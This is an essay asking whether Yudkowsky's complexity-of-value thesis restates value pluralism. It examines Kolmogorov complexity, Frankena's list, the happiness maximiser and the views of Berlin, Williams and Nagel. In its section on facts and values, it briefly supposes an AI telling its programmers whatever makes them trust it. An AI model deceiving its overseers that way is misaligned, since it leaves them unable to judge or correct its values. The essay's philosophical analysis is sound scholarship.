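# Is the complexity-of-value thesis a restatement of value pluralism?

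## The question and the terms it needs

The complexity-of-value thesis is the claim that no short, directly written goal would lead a powerful AI to outcomes people would judge good. Value pluralism is the older claim, from moral philosophy, that there are several basic values and that they do not reduce to one another or to some further value. Someone who already knows value pluralism may well suspect that the complexity-of-value thesis is the same idea in programming terms.

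The similar wording of the two theses gives the suspicion some support. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a reference page of the web forum where the AI thesis took shape, describes people's ultimate values as "not strictly reducible to one another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) says pluralists hold that values are "not reducible to each other or to a supervalue", meaning a single value that would explain the worth of everything else. Both groups also oppose Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all human value to pleasure. Bentham is a standard target for pluralists, and Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the fullest statement of the AI thesis, uses his attempt as an example of failure.

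Philosophers defended value pluralism decades before the complexity-of-value thesis appeared. Isaiah Berlin, an Oxford historian of ideas, defended it in a 1958 lecture on liberty and returned to it in a 1988 lecture, "The Pursuit of the Ideal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* notes "many ambiguities and even obscurities" in his version, so anyone who compares it with a later claim has to choose a reading first. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams published essays on conflicting values in the late 1970s, and Williams reprinted his in a 1981 book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, began to argue for the complexity of value in blog posts in 2007. The Arbital entry, which he last edited in April 2016, is his mature version of the thesis.

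According to the fragility thesis, a companion to Yudkowsky's thesis, a goal that matches human values in all but a small part can yield almost nothing of worth when pursued to the limit. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling a friend's telephone number with one of the ten digits wrong, which does not connect the caller to somebody 90 per cent similar to the friend.

### Optimisers and what they aim at

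Arbital loosely describes AI alignment as the problem of creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". One approach is value alignment, which the philosopher Steve Petersen describes in *Machines learning values* (2020) as designing a future superintelligence with fundamental values similar enough to our own. He considers this the natural response to the danger such a system poses. Whether or not designers take this approach, they have to do some specification, which means stating in code, rules, examples or feedback what the system should pursue. Often they manage to state only a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want.

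Specification would matter less if we could trust a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand what its designers meant and care about it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) say the word "intelligence" encourages that hope because people associate intelligence with good qualities in general. They prefer "optimization power", meaning the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. An optimiser is a system with that ability. If an optimiser's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, its optimization power doesn't make it honest in pursuing that goal, or modest enough to decide at some point that there are enough paperclips.

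The usual way to write down an optimiser's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In the design that Petersen calls a utility agent, one part estimates how likely each possible state of the world is, and the utility function scores those states. The system then looks for the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. A plan with an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 has an expected score of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4.

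This is an idealisation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) lists the main training methods for current systems as learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, which trains a model against principles written in ordinary language. Neither requires anyone to write out a utility function over states of the world. But the complexity thesis began as a claim about a goal that somebody writes down, and it is easiest to understand in that form.

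A utility function that gives each outcome a single number can also depend on more than one value. It might assign points for friendship, knowledge and freedom, and add them up. Having a single output does not by itself make the function a supervalue, though it is hard to say whether such a sum can capture what Berlin had in mind.

Philosophers distinguish final values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which serve some further purpose. Both the complexity thesis and value pluralism are about final values. Petersen illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to treat the queen as more valuable than the knights, but it would give up the queen at once if that won the game, because the queen had only instrumental value, while winning had final value. Human reasons end in a similar way. Someone might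 want money for a holiday, the holiday for rest, and rest because it feels good, but have little to say about why feeling good matters.

### One basic value or several

Value monism is the view that there is one basic value, to which all others reduce or contribute. A monist who takes that value to be pleasure can still hold that friendship is valuable in so far as it contributes to pleasure. Value pluralism is the view that there is more than one basic value.

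The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes foundational pluralism, on which there are several values at the most basic level, from a weaker kind, on which there are several values at the level of everyday choice but one more fundamental value underneath. Nearly everyone accepts that many different things have value, so a long list of good things does not settle whether there are several basic values or one. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore accepted that many things are good but was still a monist, because he thought they all had the same property, goodness, in some amount. Williams was a foundational pluralist. In what follows, "pluralism" means the foundational kind, since a monist can accept the weaker kind.

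The opposite mistake is to count a theory's values by counting its nouns. A theory on which well-being is the only value looks monist, but it has several values if "well-being" is shorthand for pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A monist has to show that the supervalue is one thing. This will matter when the argument turns to the length of a goal, because a goal may take few words to state just because one of those words stands for a great deal.

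Pluralists often add that values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement. Incomparability is a stronger condition, in which no comparison holds between two options, so neither is better and they are not equally good. There is no unit for both friendship and money, yet most people would say that a lifelong friend is worth more than a five-pound note, so the two seem incommensurable but still comparable. Writers do not consistently distinguish the two terms (the Stanford entry uses them almost interchangeably), and pluralists disagree about whether pluralism implies either condition.

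Recent work on AI has added another use of the word "pluralism". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes a "pluralist turn" in alignment research, meaning the search for methods that accommodate diverse viewpoints. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) reports the usual three kinds as Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Roughly, an Overton pluralist system presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable one lets users direct it towards a given outlook, and a distributional one gives answers that match the spread of opinion in a population. All three concern disagreement between people. Berlin's subject was related but different, since value pluralism could be true of a single person alone on an island, torn between finishing a book and keeping a promise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* conflates the two when it says that pluralism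 recognises values as culturally relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that pluralism entails relativism. This seems right, because one can consistently hold that there are exactly five basic values and that they are the same everywhere.

### Four things "restatement" can mean

With the terms in place, the word that causes most of the trouble is "restatement". To call one claim a restatement of another may be to say any of these:

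1. The two claims have the same content. Each is true in exactly the circumstances in which the other is true.
2. They rest on the same reasons, so that an argument which damages one damages the other.
3. They have the same practical consequences. Someone who accepts the first ought to do what someone who accepts the second ought to do.
4. The later authors drew on the earlier ones, whether or not they said so.

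A claim can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For centuries European doctors held that bad air from marshes caused fevers, which was a reason to drain the marshes. Later doctors learned that mosquitoes carry malaria, which was also a reason to drain them. The two theories pass the test of consequences on that piece of advice, but they fail the test of content, since one is about air and the other about insects, and their evidence is different too. They also agree only partly in practice. Someone who thinks mosquitoes carry malaria has a reason to hang a net over the bed, but someone who fears only bad air does not, because air goes through a net.

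The fourth test is independent of the rest, because two people can reach the same idea without either taking it from the other. Most historians now think Newton and Leibniz developed the calculus independently, even though their mathematics overlapped. Arguments about originality can easily confuse overlap with borrowing. Knowing how much of Berlin's work Yudkowsky had read would not settle whether the complexity thesis restates Berlin's pluralism.

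### The charge and the reply in print

Few people have published the charge outright. The plainest statement that the two claims are the same is in *Value Pluralism and AI*, a short LessWrong post by Göran Crafte (2023). He writes that Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Fake Utility Functions" expressed "an obvious pluralism of value" and merely called it complexity. Crafte advocates pluralism and is pleased to have found an ally. He recommends the essay alongside Berlin's 1988 lecture and doesn't complain about credit. He treats the equivalence as evident, without arguing for it, and goes on to propose that international law should require every AI to adopt a document on basic values.

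The best-known dispute about LessWrong's debts to philosophy began in March 2011, when Luke Muehlhauser argued in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* that the forum's standard positions had been standard for half a century in Quinean naturalism, a movement within academic philosophy. W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher, held that philosophy is continuous with science. Plural values were not on Muehlhauser's list of shared positions, but the exchange still bears on them because Yudkowsky's reply in the comments touches on all four tests.

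Yudkowsky said that he had invented his views on the nature of morality himself, when his theory of safe AI needed them, and had searched afterwards for the "philosophical nearest neighbor". He thereby conceded considerable similarity in content, but he wrote that the philosophers' versions were built on different premises, had never been fitted to the task of designing an AI, and were not the source of his own. He added that some wheels are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". Muehlhauser answered that he was happy to take Yudkowsky's word about where the ideas came from, but that the shared assumptions were there regardless. These positions are compatible, and the two men more or less agreed that both were right. Another commenter asked which philosophers Yudkowsky had studied and what exactly was wrong with their versions. The request was fair, because it is hard to assess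 whether Yudkowsky improved on those versions without comparing them with his.

A year later Muehlhauser and Louie Helm came closest in print to a reasoned case that the alignment argument adds something, though they were not answering the charge that it repeats Berlin. They borrow openly from moral philosophers, who, they observe, have always found repugnant consequences in one another's theories. They use these findings as a source of "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for thought experiments that bring out an intuition. They then imagine an unstoppable genie, which announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. The genie has superpower, meaning that it reaches its goals by efficient methods nobody expected, and literalness, meaning that it acts on the exact rule it was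 given and not on the common sense people would read into it.

Under those conditions, a counterexample to a moral theory becomes a prediction of what the genie will do if that theory is its goal. If the goal is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with the smallest minds that can feel it. The observation that people care about more than pleasure is old, and Muehlhauser and Helm do not present it as new. The new part, if there is one, is applying that observation to an optimiser and to the problem of writing its goal. They also admit that they cannot show that every moral theory yet proposed would turn out badly in such a machine, and they invite readers to test the remaining ones themselves.

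*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that alignment researchers have not absorbed what Berlin said. The paper argues that if values have no common measure, then no consistent utility function can represent them completely, and that alignment researchers "have not reckoned with" this. The field can both repeat Berlin and neglect him if he made two claims. Alignment writers might have arrived at his view that basic values are many but neglected his view that they cannot be measured against one another.

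## What the complexity thesis says

Suppose a programmer must finish an AI before switching it on, and the AI can't learn anything more about people afterwards, either from their advice or by watching them. According to Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, such an AI would need a goal containing a large amount of data to do the right things. With a short goal, it would act badly, and making it more intelligent would not help.

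The complexity thesis goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, including making paperclips. If orthogonality is true, good behaviour isn't automatic, but a good goal could still be easy to specify, hardly longer than an instruction to make as many diamonds as possible. Yudkowsky thinks that specifying niceness takes a lot of work, though he does not think that AIs are naturally nasty.

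### Goals written directly

The thesis covers only what Yudkowsky calls "non-meta" solutions. He explained in a comment that a meta solution adds a level of indirection: the programmer gives the AI a way to find out what the goal is instead of specifying the goal directly. The AI might ask questions whenever its examples of human values are ambiguous, or it might model what its user wants and do that. Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is also a meta solution, since the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act on the result.

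A meta instruction could be short without refuting the thesis. "Ask your grandmother how she makes the soup" is a short recipe only because your grandmother knows the long one. Yudkowsky thinks meta instructions are the right place to look, but he doesn't claim that anyone has one that works, and he describes even the narrower versions of the problem as unsolved. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he recommends that designers have an AI learn human values in detail, and he warns against the common reaction of proposing a simple design that supposedly suffices.

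He also says the thesis is true exactly when, given workable and acceptable methods of building AI, there is no reliably knowable way to write the AI's own goal briefly so that running the AI achieves enough of the possible value. "Enough" might mean 90 per cent of what was possible, or even 20 per cent, so the thesis claims more than that a short goal would fall slightly short of perfection. Because the goal must be reliably knowable, the thesis still holds if some short goal would work but nobody could tell it apart from the thousands that would not. The condition also depends on the methods of building AI, so the thesis could be true now and become false later if somebody discovered a short goal and a way to check it.

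The thesis is about how long a description of the goal must be, and doesn't imply that the resulting world would be varied. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI that inherited the full complexity of human values might still create a simple future.

### Measuring the length of a goal

Yudkowsky's measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. The string "01" repeated a thousand times is 2,000 characters long, but a program with one short line can print it. If someone tosses a coin 2,000 times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program that prints the resulting string is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

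The first 2,000 digits of pi look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a fairly short program calculates them. There is no general method for finding the shortest program for a string. We can show that something is simple by producing a short program for it, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex.

The measure depends somewhat on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "worthwhile happiness", the program "maximise worthwhile happiness" would be very short. But nobody has such a language, and anyone who created one would have to define the command, which is the original task.

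A more serious difficulty is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. An earlier statement of the thesis, on the LessWrong Wiki, is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. That might be false. Yudkowsky himself imagines a very simple machine that re-runs the history of evolution, creates and discards a hundred billion intelligent species, and picks out one that resembles humanity. The program would be short, so the values it found would be simple in the strict sense. But it would need an absurd amount of computing power, and it would create and destroy vast numbers of thinking beings. The Arbital truth condition excludes such a program as neither workable nor acceptable, which makes the Arbital version a weaker and more plausible claim than the wiki's.

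Yudkowsky derives the thesis from narrower propositions about the intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility of value. The fragility proposition concerns small errors in an otherwise correct goal.

Intrinsic complexity is the claim that what we want from an AI consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. A twelve-by-twelve multiplication table has 144 entries, but anyone who can multiply can fill them all in. A list of 144 people's birthdays is just as long, but knowing 143 of them doesn't help you work out the last. Yudkowsky thinks human values are more like the birthdays.

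Incompressibility is the proposition that attempts to reduce these values to some simple principle fail, and that no simple instruction would happen to produce good outcomes either. The second part adds to the first because an instruction can achieve aims it doesn't describe. A parent might want a child to sleep well, learn new words and feel loved, and "Read her a story at bedtime" may achieve all three without describing any of them. A simple instruction to an AI could conceivably produce a good world in the same way, but Yudkowsky expects that none will. He admits that he has no single demonstration of this, because people have proposed so many simple principles for so many different reasons. One of his cautionary examples is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to better compression of sensory information.

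### Frankena's list

To make the thesis plausible, Yudkowsky starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, fair distribution, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes it as one of the most comprehensive lists anyone has suggested, though it conspicuously omits wild places and animal species.

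The list has more than one item, and many of the items seem to have no short definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. For instance, it is hard to write down what distinguishes adventures worth having from those that are merely dangerous. Yudkowsky concludes that the list would not fit into one page of Python code. He adds that nobody could be certain of this without first settling what makes a value judgement correct.

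Alignment writers present the list as Frankena's own inventory. The Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, titles it *William Frankena's list of terminal values*, using "terminal" to mean final. But in his textbook *Ethics* (second edition, 1973), Frankena offered the list as a set of candidates that other writers had considered, and noted that the items overlap. He would keep all of them only if what is good in itself is the experience of each. In his view, knowing a truth has this kind of value, but a truth that nobody knows does not. He then suggested that, leaving aside the overall shape of a life, two factors make these experiences good: some kind of satisfaction and some kind of excellence.

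So Frankena had already compressed the list considerably, and its length alone is weak evidence for the complexity thesis. But it isn't clear that his shorter version would help a programmer. By excellence he meant meeting a standard appropriate to the activity, and the standards for gymnastics, painting and historical research differ, so someone would have to write each one down. He also held that contentment and beatitude are different kinds of satisfaction with no common measure, which rules out simply adding up amounts. His two factors are brief in English because the words "satisfaction" and "excellence" cover so much. Frankena's shorter list therefore weakens Yudkowsky's point about the number of items more than his point about the definitions of individual terms.

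### The happiness maximiser

Another way to shorten the list is to treat some items as means to others. People are generally happier with some freedom, so perhaps an AI designed to maximise only happiness would protect freedom as well. Yudkowsky replies that this depends on how powerful the AI is. If it can only make small changes, giving people a little more freedom may be a good way to make them happier. A very powerful AI can choose from all the ways to produce happiness, and freedom is unlikely to be the best. The outcome that maximises happiness would be something like a huge number of brains, all set to feel as happy as possible, with no choices to make.

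This gives a general test for any claim that we want A only for the sake of B. If some third thing, C, would produce more B than A does, and we would still be sorry to trade A for C, then we don't want A only for the sake of B. Moore used a similar comparison against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found it absurd to prefer a world of nothing but pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love and beauty.

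Someone who believes that only pleasure matters can keep that view despite both arguments and accept the brains as the best possible outcome. For everyone else, the argument shows that a hard enough search for the maximum of one thing can produce it without the other things that usually accompany it in human life.

The obvious fix is to ask for *worthwhile* happiness, and Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain to an AI what that means. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a person living in a convincing simulation. The programmer objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a real relationship a good one to be happy about. Each of the programmer's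 explanations adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that may still give the right intuition. He assumes that the AI can't guess the next answer. A present-day language model could give quite a lot of detail about good relationships without help, but it learned to do so from an enormous amount of human writing. Its success therefore does not show that anyone could have written the answers into a short goal. Yudkowsky compares the task to writing, by hand, a formal rule that picks out pictures of cats, which nobody can do even though most people can recognise a cat.

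### Where the complexity might come from

*Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay, gives Yudkowsky's explanation of how human values became so complicated. Natural selection has, in effect, one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies carried by its relatives. But people do not want inclusive genetic fitness. They invented condoms, and nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

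In principle, he argues, selection could have produced creatures that cared only about reproducing. They would eat because they understood that they needed food to reproduce, and would give up sweets once sweets became harmful. But early animals could not work out that eating fat now would help them survive the winter, mate in the spring and have offspring in the summer. Selection instead favoured brains that found fat rewarding, along with sex, nest-building, strong alliances and many other things that tended to go with reproduction. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get these same rewards, because that required a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around one explicit aim. Selection's single criterion had become, in his phrase, "a thousand shards of desire". We now act on many of these desires whether or not they help us reproduce, for instance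 by listening to Bach or eating chocolate.

The essay explains why people have many drives, which is a good answer to anyone who expects human values to be simple because one simple process produced them. But a drive such as a craving for sugar isn't obviously a value, since a person can have it and wish it would go away.

### Why facts might be different

Yudkowsky thinks that good reasoning about facts reduces to a few principles, but that value does not. Roughly speaking, good factual reasoning requires us to prefer simpler hypotheses and those that fit the evidence. The abilities our ancestors used to find fruit, avoid poisonous snakes and notice who was plotting against them were general enough for their descendants to discover general relativity, although natural selection had never acted on skill at physics. Since value has no such general core, according to Yudkowsky, an AI that handles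 three moral problems well may fail a fourth that is unlike them. If an AI did seem to produce correct moral answers with no apparent source, he would suspect that it had learned to say whatever made its programmers trust it.

Yudkowsky (2015) supports this contrast in *The Value Loading Problem* with David Hume's observation that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is. We can imagine two minds with exactly the same beliefs, one of which prefers a thriving civilisation to a universe of paperclips while the other has the opposite preference. A utility function therefore contains information that no set of beliefs supplies, and an AI could understand the world perfectly without acquiring our goals.

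However, this doesn't show that much information is missing. The two minds in the example differ only in which of two outcomes they prefer, and a single bit can record that. Hume's point gives a reason to think that an AI won't pick up human values merely by learning facts, but the claim that there are a great many of them needs separate support.

### The counting argument

Yudkowsky gives a mathematical reason to expect attempts at compression to fail. Most 1,000-byte strings have no short description, and he says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them compress to 990 bytes.

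Yudkowsky's figure of 1 in 1,024 is true but far too cautious. At eight bits per byte, a 1,000-byte string has 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 such strings. A program of at most 990 bytes has at most 7,920 bits, so there are fewer than 2^7921 such programs. Each program produces at most one string, so the share of strings that compress this far is below 2^7921 divided by 2^8000, which is 1 in 2^79, or about 1 in 6 × 10^23. Since 1,024 is 2^10, Yudkowsky seems to have given the figure for saving ten bits instead of ten bytes.

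The calculation applies to strings picked at random, so the argument is weaker than the corrected number makes it look. Hardly any strings as long as a novel can be compressed to less than half their size, but a long English novel can, because novelists don't choose their words at random. Evolution didn't produce human values at random either. They come from related drives, in brains that use much of the same machinery for all of them, and they could easily contain a lot of pattern.

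The counting argument can't establish that human values consist of many independent facts. If we already knew that they did, we wouldn't need the argument, because facts that are independent in this sense do not compress. The argument is still a fair warning to anyone who expects a neat formula to exist simply because neat formulas are attractive. Yudkowsky's examples of failed reductions seem to be better evidence, although past failures can't rule out a later success.

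### Simple values that nobody has found

The best-known objection from within LessWrong starts from the gap in the evolutionary account. *What's wrong with simplicity of value* proposes that our actual values are the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after thinking long enough for their general principles and particular judgements to fit together. Much of what we now seem to value might turn out to be mere behaviour, which we would discard on reflection. If so, the godshatter argument is "not sufficient" to show that our values are complex. The wiki entry similarly concedes that the morally relevant values might be a manageable subset of the whole.

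One commenter asked whether the poster would really discard boredom, which stops people from repeating one pleasant experience forever. The poster thought it plausible that they would. They said boredom was certainly an emotion, but the only reason they could find for turning it into a preference was a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which seemed to them a poor basis for a value.

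How much a person discards may depend on how much they already like simple principles. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares moral theorising to fitting a curve to our intuitions, and points out that ethicists weigh the elegance of the principles against the accuracy of the fit differently. Someone who wants a very smooth curve will ignore more of the points. Another commenter on the LessWrong post similarly said that the result of reflection depends on where a person starts, so two people could reflect with equal care and end up with values of very different complexity.

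Several commenters defended the thesis. One argued that simple values are so rare among possible values that we should not take them seriously without strong evidence, just as we should not expect the air in a room to gather in one corner. This is close to the counting argument and has the same weakness, since reflection doesn't pick values at random and may lead to simpler ones. A more concrete reply was that even utilitarianism, supposedly among the simplest moral theories, leaves many questions open. A programmer would have to decide what counts as a pain or a preference, whether to maximise the total or the average, and what to do about infinite populations, and utilitarians have made little progress on such questions in sixty years. The poster answered that utilitarians had little reason to try until recently. If all values are complex in this way, human values may also be no more complex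 than those of a machine that maximises pleasure.

In the best reply, one commenter granted that our values may turn out to be simple. But as long as nobody knows the simple formula, the commenter pointed out, we can only give an AI our present knowledge, which is confused and not at all simple. This fits the Arbital truth condition well, because a short goal that nobody can identify is not "reliably knowable". The poster still saw a practical difference, because researchers might find a simple answer within a few decades and write it into an AI directly, a plan that would be hopeless if the answer were complex.

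A commenter on the Arbital entry took the reply further and suggested that what matters is whether we are ready to commit irrevocably to one exact statement of what we want. We obviously aren't, and the commenter thought we wouldn't be even if everyone were certain that the only thing worth having was as much diamond as possible. That seems right, since somebody would still have to define diamond and be sure of the definition. But this defends the warning about AI by changing its subject from what human values are like to what anyone can safely write down. The warning would then apply even to people with only one basic value.

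## What Berlin, Williams and Nagel claimed

If people came to understand their own values well enough, a warning about what they can safely write down would lose its force, but value pluralism would not. In the closing part of his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Berlin (1958) held that definite answers about how to live are impossible in principle, even for "wholly good and rational men" with "wholly clear ideas". If he was right, knowing our values better would often just show us more clearly what we have to give up.

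Williams and Nagel agreed with Berlin that there are several basic values, but each focused on a different problem. Berlin mostly asked whether all good things could exist together. Williams was more concerned with what a person may still regret after choosing correctly, and Nagel with how anyone manages to decide.

### Berlin on ends that clash

In "The Pursuit of the Ideal", a 1988 address printed in The New York Review of Books, Berlin described how his own views changed. As a student at Oxford, he had noticed that the great philosophers shared three assumptions: that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together into a single whole.

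Reading Machiavelli made Berlin realise that supreme values might be incompatible, which he says came as something of a shock. Machiavelli wanted a state like the Roman Republic, which needs proud and forceful citizens, and he observed that people who practise Christian humility will not build one. He did not condemn humility, and he gave no higher standard for choosing between the two ways of life. Berlin then found the same idea, applied to whole societies, in the eighteenth-century writers Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder. According to Vico, the Homeric Greeks were cruel and oppressive, but they also created the *Iliad*, which a more enlightened age could not have created.

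Values also clash within one society and within one person. In Berlin's best-known example, "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". An artist may produce a masterpiece while his family lives in squalor, and we can understand both the person who would give up the masterpiece and the person who would not.

Someone who believes in a final harmony can accept all of these examples but say that the conflicts come from scarcity, stupidity or bad institutions, and that a good enough society would end them. In 1958 Berlin answered mainly from experience. He argued that nobody has a guarantee in advance that all good things are compatible, and that ordinary life gives us no reason to suppose they are. But he also called it a necessary truth that we cannot have everything. Experience alone can't establish that, because even if every society so far has had to choose between two goods, a future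 one might not.

Berlin makes a better argument in the 1988 address, based on what the words mean. If somebody promises a world where justice and mercy never conflict, he replies that they must be using those names for something other than the values we know. Suppose a judge has to sentence a guilty man. Strict justice means giving him the sentence he deserves, and mercy means giving him less. No amount of money or goodwill lets her do both in full. In a world with no crime, no judge would face this choice, but nobody would show mercy to the guilty either, so that world would avoid the conflict by doing without one of the goods.

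This is why Berlin calls the perfect whole "conceptually incoherent" and not merely out of reach. The argument works better for some of his examples than for others. Spontaneity and careful planning may be hard to combine in one person, but a society can have both impulsive poets and methodical administrators. But Berlin claims only that *some* great goods exclude one another, and one such pair, such as justice and mercy, is enough to rule out a world that contains every good in full.

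Berlin also claims that human goals are "not all of them commensurable". He thought that grading all values on one scale would turn moral decisions into calculations a slide rule could do. Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that Berlin sometimes called values incommensurable when he meant that people could not fully achieve them together. But Berlin knew the difference, since in a remark that UnHerd quotes he names the incommensurability of some values, "and still more the incompatibility", as central to ethics and politics.

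Berlin says people can balance conflicting values and reach compromises, such as a certain amount of liberty and a certain amount of equality in a given situation, as long as they don't treat any order of priority as final. He doesn't conclude that choices between such values are irrational, and he suspects that utilitarian solutions do good more often than not.

### Relativism and liberty

Berlin thought his friend, the historian Arnaldo Momigliano, was wrong to take Vico and Herder for relativists. A relativist says that I like coffee, you like champagne, and there is nothing more to discuss. A pluralist thinks that people can use their imagination to understand the ends of a distant culture, and see how someone could live by them and still be fully human, even if they condemn those ends.

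Berlin also thought the number of possible ends is limited. An outsider can understand people who worship trees because the trees are sacred to Athena. But if they worship trees only because trees are made of wood, and can say nothing more about it, Berlin does not know what they mean. He also saw no justification for compromise over slavery or over torturing people for pleasure.

Berlin calls the values that pass this test objective, meaning that people pursue them for their own sake and that other people can recognise them as human ends. This modest kind of objectivity won't satisfy someone who thinks that moral truths would hold even if humans had never existed, but it does distinguish his view from the view that values are tastes.

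Berlin's political conclusion is easier to separate from his pluralism. He said that pluralism entails a measure of "negative" liberty, or freedom from interference. He reasoned that people who must choose between ultimate ends have reason to value the freedom to choose, and that this freedom would lose its importance in a perfectly harmonious world. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects this inference on the ground that pluralism creates no presumption in favour of liberty.

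The objection seems right. If liberty is one basic value among several, a ruler can accept everything Berlin says about values and still put public order first. Berlin denied that liberty is always the dominant consideration, and gave compulsory education as an example of a restriction most of us accept. Getting from pluralism to liberalism requires a further premise about how much choosing for oneself matters, but Berlin's claims about values don't depend on that premise.

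### Williams on conflict and loss

Williams opens *Conflicts of values* (1981) by crediting Berlin with insisting that values are plural, irreducible and liable to conflict. He says it follows that we cannot conceive of people eliminating every conflict of values without losing something of value on the way. It is often quite easy to get rid of a conflict by giving up one of the values. For example, a man who feels torn between his work and his children can stop caring whether he sees his children.

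Williams put particular weight on conflicts between values within a single person. Queloz (2023), in *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, quotes him as saying that one person with "a more generous range of human values" can find the whole conflict between liberty and equality in himself. The typical conflict, he says, is not a battle between single-minded egalitarians and single-minded libertarians.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that careful definition could remove this conflict. He proposed defining liberty as only the part of a person's freedom that a government would be wrong to restrict. A fair tax then takes some of a rich man's freedom, because he can no longer spend the money as he likes, but none of his liberty, so liberty and equality cannot conflict. Dworkin complained that pluralists skip the hard work of showing, for each value, why we should prefer the understanding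 of it that produces the conflict.

Pluralists do have that work to do, but Dworkin's definition doesn't remove the conflict between equality and plain freedom. To remove that conflict too, he has to maintain that the taxpayer lost nothing valuable in losing that freedom. Williams thought that people on the losing side of a political decision need a way to say what they have lost. According to Queloz, he also thought the winners need to be able to acknowledge this loss if they want the losers to accept the result.

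Williams separated four things that people might mean when they call values incommensurable. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. There is no single currency in which people can settle every conflict of values.
2. Some conflicts cannot be settled by appeal to a further value, independent of the values in conflict.
3. Some conflicts cannot be rationally settled by appeal to any value, whether or not it is one of those in conflict.
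4. No conflict of values can ever be rationally settled.

A utilitarian who converts everything into happiness has to deny the statement about a single currency. A more cautious opponent of Williams could accept it and still think that some value settles each conflict, though it might be health in one and fairness in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Henry Richardson's similar distinction between one common value for all conflicts and a common value for each.

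Williams accepted that values have no single common measure, but he rejected the claim that no conflict between them can be rationally settled. The second claim is much stronger. A woman choosing between finishing a chapter and taking a child with a broken arm to hospital can have good reasons to choose the hospital without a common measure for the two options.

Williams's best-known contribution concerns what happens after such a choice. He contrasted moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs. Suppose one timetable lists a train at 9.10 and another lists it at 9.40. Once a traveller learns that the train leaves at 9.40, she has no reason to believe the other timetable, and it would be odd for her to regret rejecting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that rationality requires us to think conflicts between beliefs can ultimately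 be eliminated, but doesn't require us to think the same of ethical conflicts.

Two obligations can both be genuine even though a person can meet only one of them. Williams's example is Agamemnon, the king in Aeschylus' play, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Even if this was the right decision, his obligation to his daughter was still genuine. It leaves a moral remainder, which is what someone loses, and may reasonably regret, even when they choose correctly between conflicting values. Reviewing *Moral Luck* in the London Review of Books, Stuart Hampshire took Williams to expect some conflicts of principle that nobody can resolve, a few of them tragic. But a moral remainder doesn't require an unresolvable conflict, since it can follow even an easy decision.

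### Nagel on deciding without a ranking

Nagel (1977) wrote *The Fragmentation of Value* in reply to a paper on the professions by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and he began with medicine. A patient's interests compete with medical research and the training of doctors, both of which help future patients. A doctor may have reasons of many kinds but can do only one thing, and Nagel describes the general problem as a disparity between "the fragmentation of value and the singleness of decision".

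He doesn't count every hard decision as a conflict of values. If a doctor hesitates between chemotherapy and surgery because nobody knows which works better, she is missing a fact. In what Nagel calls a practical conflict, she could know the outcome of each option and all the points for and against, and still be unable to combine them in one judgement. She could not even call the options evenly balanced, because an even balance requires comparable quantities. (Economists would say that her preferences are incomplete.)

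The worst cases are genuine dilemmas, in which there are decisive reasons for each of two incompatible actions. Someone choosing between two identical tins of soup can toss a coin, since it makes no difference which tin they get. In a dilemma the choice matters a great deal, so tossing a coin means acting without a reason when the person needs one. Whatever they do, they act against reasons they can't claim to have outweighed.

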